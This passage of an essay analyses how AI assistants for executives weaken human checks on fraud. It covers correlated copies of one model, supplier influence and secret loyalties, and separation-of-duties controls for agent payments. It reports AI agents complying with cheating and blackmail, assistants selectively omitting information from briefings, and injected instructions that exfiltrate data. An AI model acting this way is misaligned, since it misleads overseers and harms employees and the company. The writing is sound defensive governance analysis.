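The historical part of this argument is well supported, since coups have failed when soldiers refused to fire. The part about AI is a prediction, and Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems much more capable than an office assistant. Controlling a company also gives someone much less power than controlling a country, and a chief executive doesn't control the courts, regulators and banks outside the company. The argument still applies on a smaller scale, because fraud and the abuse of employees also usually require several people.

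Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary manufacturer wants to hide a cash shortage from the bank by diverting employees' pension contributions. Eight people would have to act, including the pensions manager, the financial controller and the clerk who releases the payment. If each has an 80% chance of obeying and decides independently, the chance that all eight obey is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If an assistant does six of the jobs without objecting, only two people have to obey, and the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

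The chance of exposure also falls when fewer people know about the order. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 34% with eight people and 10% with two.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and the calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the chief executive gives up after a refusal, but a leader can often ask someone else. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. If the manufacturer's chief executive can ask one other person after each refusal, and that person also obeys with a probability of 0.8, the chance of filling all eight posts is 72%. But in most cases where all eight posts are filled, at least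 one person has refused and knows why. Public anger over how Nixon obtained the dismissal contributed to his resignation ten months later.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but they watch each other. In an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, up to the highest level. In a later version, each volunteer sat beside two actors who refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 went on to the end. This suggests that one visible refusal can make others more likely, though an office differs from a laboratory. The manufacturer's eight employees might therefore be a stronger check than the calculation implies, if they know about each other.

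### Why eight copies may be one vote

The chief executive might replace all eight people with AI agents, one for each job. If all eight agents run on the same model, they may behave more like one person than eight, which would leave fewer independent checks than the organisation chart shows.

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. If the model complies with the pension order when acting as the controller, it will probably also comply when acting as the payment clerk. If all eight copies always made the same decision, and each had an 80% chance of complying, the order would go through 80% of the time.

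| Who must carry out the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| Eight people, each asked once | 17% |
| Two people, with an assistant doing the rest | 64% |
| Eight people, with one replacement for each refusal | 72% |
| Eight copies of one model that always decide alike | 80% |

Real copies don't agree perfectly, because they have different instructions, see different documents, and give answers that contain some randomness. But Anthropic warns in its constitution that copies' choices are highly correlated and that their mistakes add up. In Anthropic's snack shop, the agent that approved requests shared many of the blind spots of the agent that made them.

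Buying models from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study covered errors of knowledge and reasoning, not whether models agree about which orders to refuse.

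A copy also differs from a colleague in what it remembers. A controller who has refused to touch the pension money will be suspicious if the chief executive comes back with a more innocent explanation. An assistant in a new conversation may have no record of the first request. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Letting the assistant remember refused requests would close this gap, but only if the chief executive couldn't delete the record.

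The same problem could affect the directors who are supposed to supervise the chief executive. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors use AI to summarise board papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant drafts the board papers and leaves out the pension money because it judges the transfer routine. A director who asks a copy of the same model for the most important omissions may not be told about the transfer either.

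### Who gains power over the executive

An executive who relies on an assistant for information also gives power to the people who control the assistant. At the manufacturer, the chief executive is too busy to set up the assistant and asks the chief of staff to do it. The chief of staff is running a plant reorganisation and adds a standing instruction to send complaints about the reorganisation to the chief of staff, to save the chief executive's time. The instruction may be well meant, but it keeps the complaints out of the morning briefing. The chief executive, who has never read the instructions, sees no complaints and concludes that the reorganisation is going well.

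A short instruction can have this much effect. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. People noticed within hours because the answers were strange and public. An instruction that moved one subject down a private list would be much harder to notice.

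The supplier can change an assistant's judgement for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI had not intended this, but a chief executive using ChatGPT to test a plan would have started getting less critical advice without anyone at their own company deciding on the change.

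Privacy technology doesn't remove this kind of influence. Zuckerberg told Sources that Muse runs on a confidential virtual machine whose contents even Meta can't see. That would help stop Meta's employees from reading an executive's mail, but Meta could still release a new version of the model that ranks the mail differently.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that someone with enough access to a model's training could deliberately give it a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users while working for someone else. They add that such loyalties could be hard to detect. Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviours in experiments, so the threat is technically realistic, but there is no well-documented case of a supplier using a secret loyalty to steer a chief executive.

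### A court accepts that suppliers are a risk

The US government has argued in court that a supplier's influence over its model is dangerous in itself. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

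The ruling may not be final. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in August a California court found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. American judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so a ruling for the government is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Still, the reasoning also applies to a company. A chief executive who depends on one supplier's assistant can't fully control what it will refuse to do or how it will behave after the next update. That may be good for the executive's employees. A supplier that trains its model to refuse illegal orders gains some power over the executive and uses it to protect everyone else, so removing the supplier's influence would also remove that protection.

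### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government went further than Meta and gave an AI system a public office. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. The state's information agency, AKSHI, had developed it with Microsoft.

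The appeal is obvious in a country with a long record of rigged contracts, because a program can't be bribed and has no relatives to favor. But a program can't hold power as a minister does. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which formally added to his responsibilities as prime minister. In practice, much would depend on the people who wrote Diella's instructions and chose the information it received. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be or how it would deal with the risk of manipulation.

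In December 2025 AKSHI's director and deputy director were put under house arrest at the request of Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors, who suspected them of rigging tenders. The accusations aren't evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but they show why it matters who runs the system. A bidder who can't bribe the minister can still try to bribe the people who maintain it, and fewer outsiders know who those people are.

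### What human gatekeepers do badly

These systems should be compared with real staff, not an ideal staff. People who control access to a leader have often used that control for themselves or for a cause, some with the best of intentions. After President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith decided which papers he saw. In her memoir she insisted that she made no decisions about public affairs, only about "what was important and what was not" and when to bring matters to him. Officials waited weeks for answers, and the public didn't know how ill the president was.

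Unlike Edith Wilson, who kept no such list, an AI assistant can record everything it received, everything it showed the executive and what it left out. Such a record might also have settled part of the argument about Biden's pardons, where investigators found that one meeting had no written record from the time. The benefit depends on the product and on who holds the log. If a chief executive can delete the log, it may help them remember what happened, but it doesn't make them more accountable. No public information shows who could inspect the records of Zuckerberg's agent.

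Leaders may also hear bad news sooner. The Next Web's *Meta's CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) describes Zuckerberg's project as an admission that valuable information is often lost or delayed inside large companies. The launch of NASA's space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a well-known example. The night before, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final launch decision never learned about the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board. An agent that could read the engineers' charts might have shown them to those officials before they decided.

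That benefit could shrink once employees know that the chief executive's agent reads what they write. An engineer may be frank with a manager but more guarded in a file that the head of the company can search. Meta's staff reacted angrily when the company began to record their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train agents, and Meta paused the programme in June. They were objecting to surveillance and feared being replaced, so their reaction is only indirect evidence that people would write less frankly if an agent could read their work.

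Even with complete information, an assistant has to choose what to emphasise. For example, The Next Web reports that, by Meta's own figures, changes to the code of its internal systems rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. If a chief executive asked whether the AI programme was working, an assistant could give a true and encouraging answer by citing only the first figure. Meta's chief technology officer had put the first two figures in the same post, so a good assistant would probably have found both.

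Ottino and Uzzi distinguish two kinds of friction. Coordination friction comes from scheduling, approvals and paperwork, and AI can remove much of it with obvious benefits. Cognitive friction comes from people who interpret the same evidence differently or remember that the company tried the idea three years ago. Ottino and Uzzi worry that an agent that has learned from a leader's own questions will repeat the leader's own views, and they recommend using AI to look for evidence against those views. Their article is a commentary and reports no experiment, but GPT-4o's flattery of users shows that the worry is reasonable.

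An executive can follow their advice today by asking the assistant for the strongest objections to a plan. It may well produce better ones than a nervous subordinate would. But the executive faces no penalty for ignoring them. When a finance director objects, the chief executive has to consider that the director might resign, tell the board or refuse to sign the accounts.

### Can an assistant refuse?

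Some of that pressure could come from the model itself. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If a model reliably refused, the correlation between copies would work against the chief executive. A model that refused the pension order once would probably refuse it in all eight jobs, and the chief executive couldn't get round the refusal by promoting a more obedient copy.

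The evidence so far gives less reason for confidence. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the dice rolls they reported, sometimes through a human or AI agent. When told to cheat as much as possible, most human agents refused to go that far, but the AI models usually complied. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, which a dishonest executive is unlikely to add. Those models are now old and the stakes were tiny, so newer models may well behave better when asked to help with a serious crime. But in one of this year's simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped its user blackmail a fellow board member.

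Many improper orders also look ordinary to someone who sees only one task, such as "Transfer $400,000 from account A to account B." Of the eight employees at the manufacturer, perhaps only the pensions manager would know that account A held other people's money. An assistant that handles all the steps might recognise that an order is improper better than any one of them could, if the executive has let it see the relevant documents. But an executive who wants to hide the purpose can split the work into separate conversations.

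Staff can also do more than refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can raise concerns and decline to continue, but for now it should basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement isn't yet good enough. This is a sensible precaution, since an agent can easily misread a company's accounts. Claude could therefore decline to continue, as Vinson and Normand considered doing, but it could not go to the regulator if the audit committee ignored its concerns, as Cooper could have done.

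Most chief executives would have to accept the refusals that their supplier has trained into the model. But Meta trains its own models, so if Zuckerberg's agent runs on one of them, his own employees decide what it should refuse to do for him.

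## Separation of duties for an executive's assistant

A company that buys an AI assistant can decide which parts of a transaction the assistant may carry out, even though the supplier controls what it is trained to refuse. Separation of duties, which is much older than computers, depends on that decision.

### From paper vouchers to software

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes how an office traditionally issued a cheque. One clerk prepared a voucher with the amount to pay and the account to pay it from. A supervisor approved it, and a different clerk wrote the cheque. In a paper system, this arrangement worked only if staff refused to handle improper vouchers and auditors caught the ones that got through.

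Early research on computer security paid more attention to military secrets than to business records. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses worry mainly about integrity, meaning that their records are correct and only the right people can change them. Their policy combined separation of duties with an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In a well-formed transaction, a user can change the books only through an approved procedure that leaves them consistent.

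Sandhu worked out how software could enforce separation of duties. A clerk may prepare one voucher and write the cheque for another, but can't do both for the same voucher, so the system has to record who performed each step of each payment. Sandhu also wanted the work split among separate programs, with no one programmer able to change them all, although some experts thought a single program might as well do everything once programs made the decisions. For AI agents, this means that whoever writes the instructions for an agent that requests payments shouldn't also write them for an agent that approves payments.

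Federal agencies and many companies use *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency, NIST. Under its separation-of-duties control, an organisation identifies the duties it needs to divide and sets people's access accordingly. Under "least privilege", each user, and each program acting for a user, gets only the access its task requires. Dual authorisation requires approval from "two authorized individuals", so an executive and the executive's own software wouldn't count as two.

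NIST wrote these controls before AI agents were common. By October 2026 it was planning versions for agents but had posted only an outline for predictive AI, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (A September executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is also working on how to identify agents and control what they may do. It set out the questions in February, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and was still collecting comments in November, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, a company has to adapt the existing controls itself.

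### A $480,000 payment

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $480,000 for a steel press. An intruder who controls the supplier's mailbox sends the invoice from the supplier's real address, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks. The press, the price and the invoice number are all genuine, but the bank account belongs to the intruder. An assistant that checked the sender's address and looked for a purchase order would find nothing wrong.

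The company divides the payment into four steps, and the assistant may hold only one of them.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it | Could the assistant do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Matching the invoice to the order and delivery, and entering the payment | The assistant | This is the best place for it, because people can still reject its work |
| Approval | Deciding that the company owes the money and that the account is the supplier's | The chief executive and a non-executive director | No, because this payment needs human judgement |
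| Release | Instructing the bank | The treasurer | Only with great caution, because a transfer is hard to reverse |
| Reconciliation | Comparing the bank statement with the invoice and the supplier's own records | An accountant who did none of the other steps | Yes, if someone else makes the request |

The payment needs two approvers because the chief executive's own limit is $250,000. If the chief executive were the only approver, they could catch the assistant's mistakes, but nobody would check the chief executive, who gives the assistant its orders. The company should therefore count the executive and the assistant as one approver.

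The restriction applies to each transaction separately, as in Sandhu's voucher system. The assistant could still approve a $2,300 travel claim that an employee had filed, because it would perform only one step of that transaction.

### Narrow access under its own name

None of this works if the assistant uses the chief executive's login, because the finance system then can't distinguish the requester from the approver. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that an agent should have its own identity, never impersonate its user, and act only on authority the user has delegated. At the manufacturer, the record would then show that the assistant prepared the request for the chief executive, and the finance system would reject any attempt by the assistant's account to approve it.

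If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, Ibrahim and Li want the authority to narrow at each step. A second agent that looks up delivery notes doesn't need permission to enter payments.

An assistant with its own identity is still a risk if it has too many permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action, so they also need to record who or what prompted each one.

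The company should therefore grant reading, drafting, sending and approving as separate permissions. To prepare the $480,000 request, the assistant needs to read the invoice, the order and the delivery note, and to create a draft in the finance system. It doesn't need to email the supplier, edit the supplier's bank details or approve anything. If the criminal's email deceived an assistant with only this access, the assistant would create a bad draft that other people still had to accept. NIST recommends reviewing permissions regularly, which matters here because AI vendors add features to their assistants after customers install them.

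The Australian guidance goes further and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A chief executive's mailbox is sensitive, so a company that took this literally would rule out most executive AI assistants. Companies are unlikely to do that, but the advice is a good reason to start by giving the assistant access to a few folders rather than the whole mailbox.

The finance system should also limit what the assistant can do by amount, by payee and by running total. The manufacturer might let one person approve a request from the assistant for up to $10,000 and require two people above that. With only this limit, one person could still approve 48 requests for $10,000 each, a total of $480,000. With a running total, the system could require two approvers for any request that takes a supplier's monthly total above $30,000, starting with the fourth $10,000 request. *A Five-Plane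 Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes the general point that an agent can take a series of permitted steps that add up to something nobody authorised.

The limit by payee matters most for the steel press, because the company has paid this supplier before but never to this bank account. If the finance system treats every changed account as a new payee, even a $500 payment to it needs two approvers and a phone call.

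Finally, the assistant must not be able to read the codes that confirm logins and transfers. If a code arrives in a mailbox the assistant reads, or in text messages shown on a computer it controls, the assistant can both start a login or transfer and confirm it. FACC's folder of cards and PINs had the same weakness. The manufacturer's treasurer could use a physical security key instead. Password-reset messages should go to a mailbox the assistant can't open.

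### When to act, ask or refuse

Permissions limit what the assistant can do, but it also needs rules for when to stop and ask. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the set of actions an organisation has authorised in advance a "delegation envelope". The assistant acts on its own inside the envelope and asks when an action is at the edge. It refuses actions outside the envelope or passes them to someone with more authority.

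An action is inside the envelope only if the assistant knows what it is supposed to do, has acceptable evidence, follows the permitted procedure and has authority for the action. The email about the steel press meets the first condition, because paying an invoice is a clear task, but it fails the second, because an email isn't acceptable evidence that a supplier has changed its bank.

For supplier payments, the manufacturer's envelope might look like this:

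| What the assistant finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The invoice matches the order, the delivery note and the bank account on file | Acts: submits the payment request |
| The invoice is 2% above the agreed price | Asks the purchasing manager |
| The invoice names a different bank account | Refuses to submit it, and alerts the clerk who keeps supplier records |
| A message in the chief executive's name says to skip the checks | Refuses, and reports the message |

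Under these rules, the assistant wouldn't submit the $480,000 request. It could still save the clerk time by collecting the order, the delivery note and both sets of bank details.

Armesto and Kolb also suggest that the assistant should need more certainty for more serious actions. If the four conditions are independent and the assistant is 95% sure of each, it is only 81% sure that all of them hold (0.95⁴). That might be enough for drafting a reply but not for paying $480,000. However, a language model's estimate of its own certainty can be badly wrong, so it is safer to write the important boundaries, such as the one for changed bank accounts, as fixed rules in the finance system.

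The envelope is a proposal that Armesto and Kolb haven't tested in a working company. They do suggest a useful test: reword a request without changing its meaning and see whether the assistant's response changes. If the assistant refuses "pay the attached" but pays when told "please settle this today as agreed", the boundary depends on wording, which a fraudster can choose.

### What the approvers have to check

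Before anyone changes the account on file, the supplier-records clerk should phone the supplier. The clerk has to use a phone number the company held before the email arrived, because the intruder may have put a new one in the email's signature. The assistant shouldn't look up the number, since it may have saved the false one. The clerk should ask the supplier to read out its account number rather than read the new one aloud for confirmation, because a busy person may just say yes. In this case the supplier would say it hadn't changed banks, which would stop the fraud.

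Of the controls described so far, only this call checks the false part of the email. The others limit what the assistant can do with the email.

Suppose instead that the clerk skips the call and changes the record. The assistant finds that the invoice matches the account on file and submits the request. Both approvers should see the invoice, the contract and a notice that the bank details changed this week, not just the assistant's summary. The summary "final payment for steel press, as agreed" would be accurate but would omit the change in bank details, which the approvers most need to know about.

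Each approval should apply to one exact document. The finance system can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. The approval covers the hash of the invoice, the amount and the account number. If any of these changes before the treasurer releases the money, the approval lapses. The system also marks each approval as used, so nobody can use it to pay the same invoice twice. Checking the hash would have stopped Joyti De-Laurey from adding instructions to papers that Scott Mead had already signed. But a hash shows only that a document hasn't changed, so it won't catch an invoice that was already false when the executive approved it.

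The second approver should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, promote or set a bonus for. In most companies that excludes the finance director and the finance staff, who could come under the same pressure as WorldCom's accounting staff. A non-executive director, who sits on the board but has no job in the company, is better placed to refuse. The director who chairs the audit committee, for example, could approve the payment for the steel press. Few payments are this large, so the work would be light.

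Some acts, such as certifying a listed company's accounts, the executive has to perform personally, and a second approver doesn't change that.

### When two approvals are worth only one

A second approver helps only to the extent that they catch frauds the first one misses. Suppose each approver misses 5% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same fraud is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if both read the same misleading summary, they will often make the same mistake. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the approvers always err together. If each approver misses a fraud with probability *p*, then:

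chance that both miss = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent approvers both make a mistake, and the second adds the effect of the mistakes they share. If *p* is 5% and the correlation is 0.5, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6%.

| Correlation | Chance that both miss a fraud | Chance that the second misses a fraud the first has missed | Expected loss on each $480,000 attempt |
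|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | $1,200 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% | $5,760 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | $12,600 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | $24,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver misses more than half of the frauds that get past the first. Adding that approver still cuts the company's losses roughly in half, but an independent one would cut them by 95%.

A less skilled approver who works independently can therefore be more useful than an expert who relies on the same information. If the non-executive director misses half of all frauds, but for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's mistakes, 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of frauds will get past both of them. That is slightly better than two experts whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The director doesn't need to know much about steel presses. Phoning the supplier's finance office personally, rather than accepting a note that someone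 has called, would do more to make the second approval independent.

An AI assistant can make two approvers more likely to make the same mistake, without anyone noticing. Before the company had one, the chief executive might have read the invoice while the director asked the treasurer about it. If both now read the assistant's three-line summary, the organisation chart still shows two approvers, but an error in the summary will mislead them both. Using a second AI agent as an approver has the same weakness if it runs on the same model, as happened with the shop at Anthropic. Pressure from above also makes shared mistakes more likely, because a subordinate who expects the chief executive to approve a payment will look less hard for reasons to refuse it.

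A company can roughly estimate its own figures by mixing harmless test invoices into the approvers' work. If two approvers each miss five out of 100, and three of the missed invoices are the same, the rate at which both fail is 3%. Rearranging the formula gives a correlation of about 0.58. With so few misses, the estimate is very uncertain, and a small company wouldn't have enough payments to hide 100 tests among them. But even a few shared misses would be a reason to check what both approvers were relying on.

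### Records, revocation and overrides

If the money does go to the criminal, the company will need a log showing who or what started the request, which documents the assistant read, what each approver saw and which rules the finance system applied. Neither the assistant nor the chief executive should be able to alter the log. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and also has permission to delete files. When an insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it does both.

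NIST recommends that people who manage access to a system not also manage its audit records. At the manufacturer, the head of internal audit could keep the log on a system that the IT department can add entries to but not edit. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone still has to check the chain from time to time and keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, in case an intruder rewrites the whole log.

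The company also needs to be able to cut off the assistant quickly. Staff should cancel its access tokens, end its logged-in sessions, remove its delegated access and hold any payments it has requested that the bank hasn't yet sent. If they only cancel the tokens, an existing session may keep working. NIST notes that some systems don't apply a change in permissions until the next time someone opens a file, and the Australian guidance describes an agent that keeps relying on permissions its system checked only at start-up. The company should practise a shutdown and time it. At least two people other than the chief executive should be able to carry one out at night without asking anyone.

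Permissions that expire automatically are a useful backup. Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as something like a contract, with conditions such as a time limit. If the assistant's right to submit payment requests lapses every Friday unless someone renews it, a forgotten assistant will lose that right within a week.

Every control also needs an exception for emergencies. NIST allows for an "audited override", which only certain people can use, under conditions the organisation has set in advance. Each use is recorded. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's critical work. If a burst pipe closes the factory on a Sunday and the only available plumber wants $15,000 before starting, the chief executive might use an override to pay without a second approver.

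The board's audit committee should review each override, including who requested it, which control they set aside, why it couldn't wait and whether the payment was genuine. The head of internal audit should take these facts from the log, because an assistant that drafts the board papers could leave an override out. No one should accept an override request that comes only by email or through the assistant, since a criminal could forge it.

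### The cost of delay

These controls slow the company down, when an assistant is meant to speed it up, but the delay would be short for most payments because the strictest controls apply only to large sums and changed accounts. In the case of the steel press, suppose the phone call and the second approval take two days, and the supplier charges 8% annual interest on late payments. The delay costs about $210. If the call reliably catches a false account, and the company would otherwise lose the whole sum, the call is worth making as long as at least one in about 2,300 such requests is fraudulent.

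That calculation leaves out staff time and the irritation of suppliers who really have changed banks. Strict controls also reject some legitimate work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested controls that included separate roles on agents that run computer commands rather than make payments. The controls cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. If a company turned away one in nine good invoices, its suppliers would soon complain. The company would need someone to deal with refusals the same day, or staff would start looking for ways around the assistant's rules.

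Sandhu warned in 1990 that users will try to bypass security that can't accommodate normal business. He thought a supervisor should be able to cover for a clerk during a lunch break without special permission, as long as the supervisor didn't then approve the same voucher. The manufacturer could likewise name a stand-in for each step, so that payments don't have to wait when the treasurer is on holiday.

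### Approval by habit

A more serious objection is that people who approve things all day stop reading them, which weakens the controls even when everyone follows the rules. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on a NIST post about agents, calls a system in which every action needs a tap "a pop-up farm". It recommends saving human approval for rare steps with large consequences.

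The advice fits the manufacturer well. If the assistant asks the chief executive to approve 60 small things a day, the $480,000 payment will look like one more routine approval. It would be better to handle small, reversible actions by fixed rules, have someone check a sample afterwards, and ask the chief executive only about the few actions that matter. Approving a large payment could also require more than the usual tap, such as typing the last four digits of the account number from the contract. In this case, those digits would not match the new account.

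Approvers who get fewer requests will still approve some out of habit. An approver who has seen 30 genuine changes of bank details will expect the next to be genuine too. Occasional test invoices also help, because approvers then know that some of what they see is false. NIST also suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to prevent collusion. Dividing duties can't stop theft if everyone involved agrees to it. Rotation may also help because a new approver may look at a familiar payment more carefully.

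### Firms with too few people

A firm with three employees can't give four steps to four people and keep a non-executive director in reserve. It can still separate the two steps that are most dangerous to combine, approving a payment and releasing it. The assistant prepares the requests, the owner might approve them, and a part-time bookkeeper might release the payments. An outside accountant could reconcile the accounts using statements received directly from the bank. Many banks let a business require two people for each transfer, so the firm may be able to enforce this separation without buying anything.

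The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* points out that a second person also catches honest errors, so a small firm has good reason to involve one even if it trusts everybody.

A sole trader has no second person to approve payments, and an assistant can only partly fill that gap. It offers some protection against outside fraud, because an assistant that compares every account number with last year's payments will catch changes that a tired owner would miss. But the owner can tell it to ignore a mismatch, so it doesn't provide independent approval. A sole trader would get more protection from a fixed rule to phone any supplier whose bank details change, and from a low daily transfer limit that the bank enforces.

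### Executives who insist

A chief executive may order the treasurer to release the money. Rules alone won't prevent this, just as they didn't stop the employee in the SEC's 2018 investigation who had unqualified subordinates approve transfers. The controls have to make it impossible for the treasurer to comply alone. If the bank itself requires the director's approval for anything above $250,000, the chief executive can't get that money released by pressuring the treasurer.

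An executive can show even a secret payment, such as one made during takeover talks, to a director, because directors have a duty to keep company business confidential. If the chief executive doesn't trust any director to know about a $480,000 payment, that distrust is a more serious problem for the board than the payment itself.

These arrangements depend on a board that will act. A chief executive who controls most of the shareholder votes, as at Meta, can replace a director who refuses too often. The log of overrides might then be most useful to people the chief executive doesn't control, such as the outside auditors or a bank that lends to the company.

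### What gets past all of these controls

Separation of duties doesn't stop an intruder who only wants to read, because reading doesn't need anyone's approval. To find the invoice for the steel press, the assistant may have been given access to a mailbox that also contains merger plans and legal advice. A thief with the assistant's token could copy all of it without triggering a payment limit. Tallam suggests stopping an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read confidential material in the same session. That could block a hidden instruction to email the merger plans to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a token and was reading the mailbox with different software.

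These controls also don't stop the assistant from giving the chief executive a distorted view of events. Suppose the money has gone to the criminal and the real supplier emails to ask why it hasn't been paid. If the assistant leaves this email out of the briefing, a second approver won't catch the omission, because there is no transaction to approve or refuse. Reconciliation would eventually reveal the loss, as long as the supplier sends its statements directly to the accountant.

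The chief executive could check the assistant by reading a random sample of the emails it leaves out. It omits 131 a day, or 655 in a five-day week. If 30 of these are complaints about the plant reorganisation that the assistant has been hiding, a sample of 20 has about a 61% chance of including at least one. If the assistant is hiding only one email, the chance of finding it is 3%. Sampling can reveal a persistent bias but will usually miss one urgent warning. To deliver such a warning, the auditor needs a way to reach the chief executive without going through the assistant, such as a direct phone number or a regular meeting in person.
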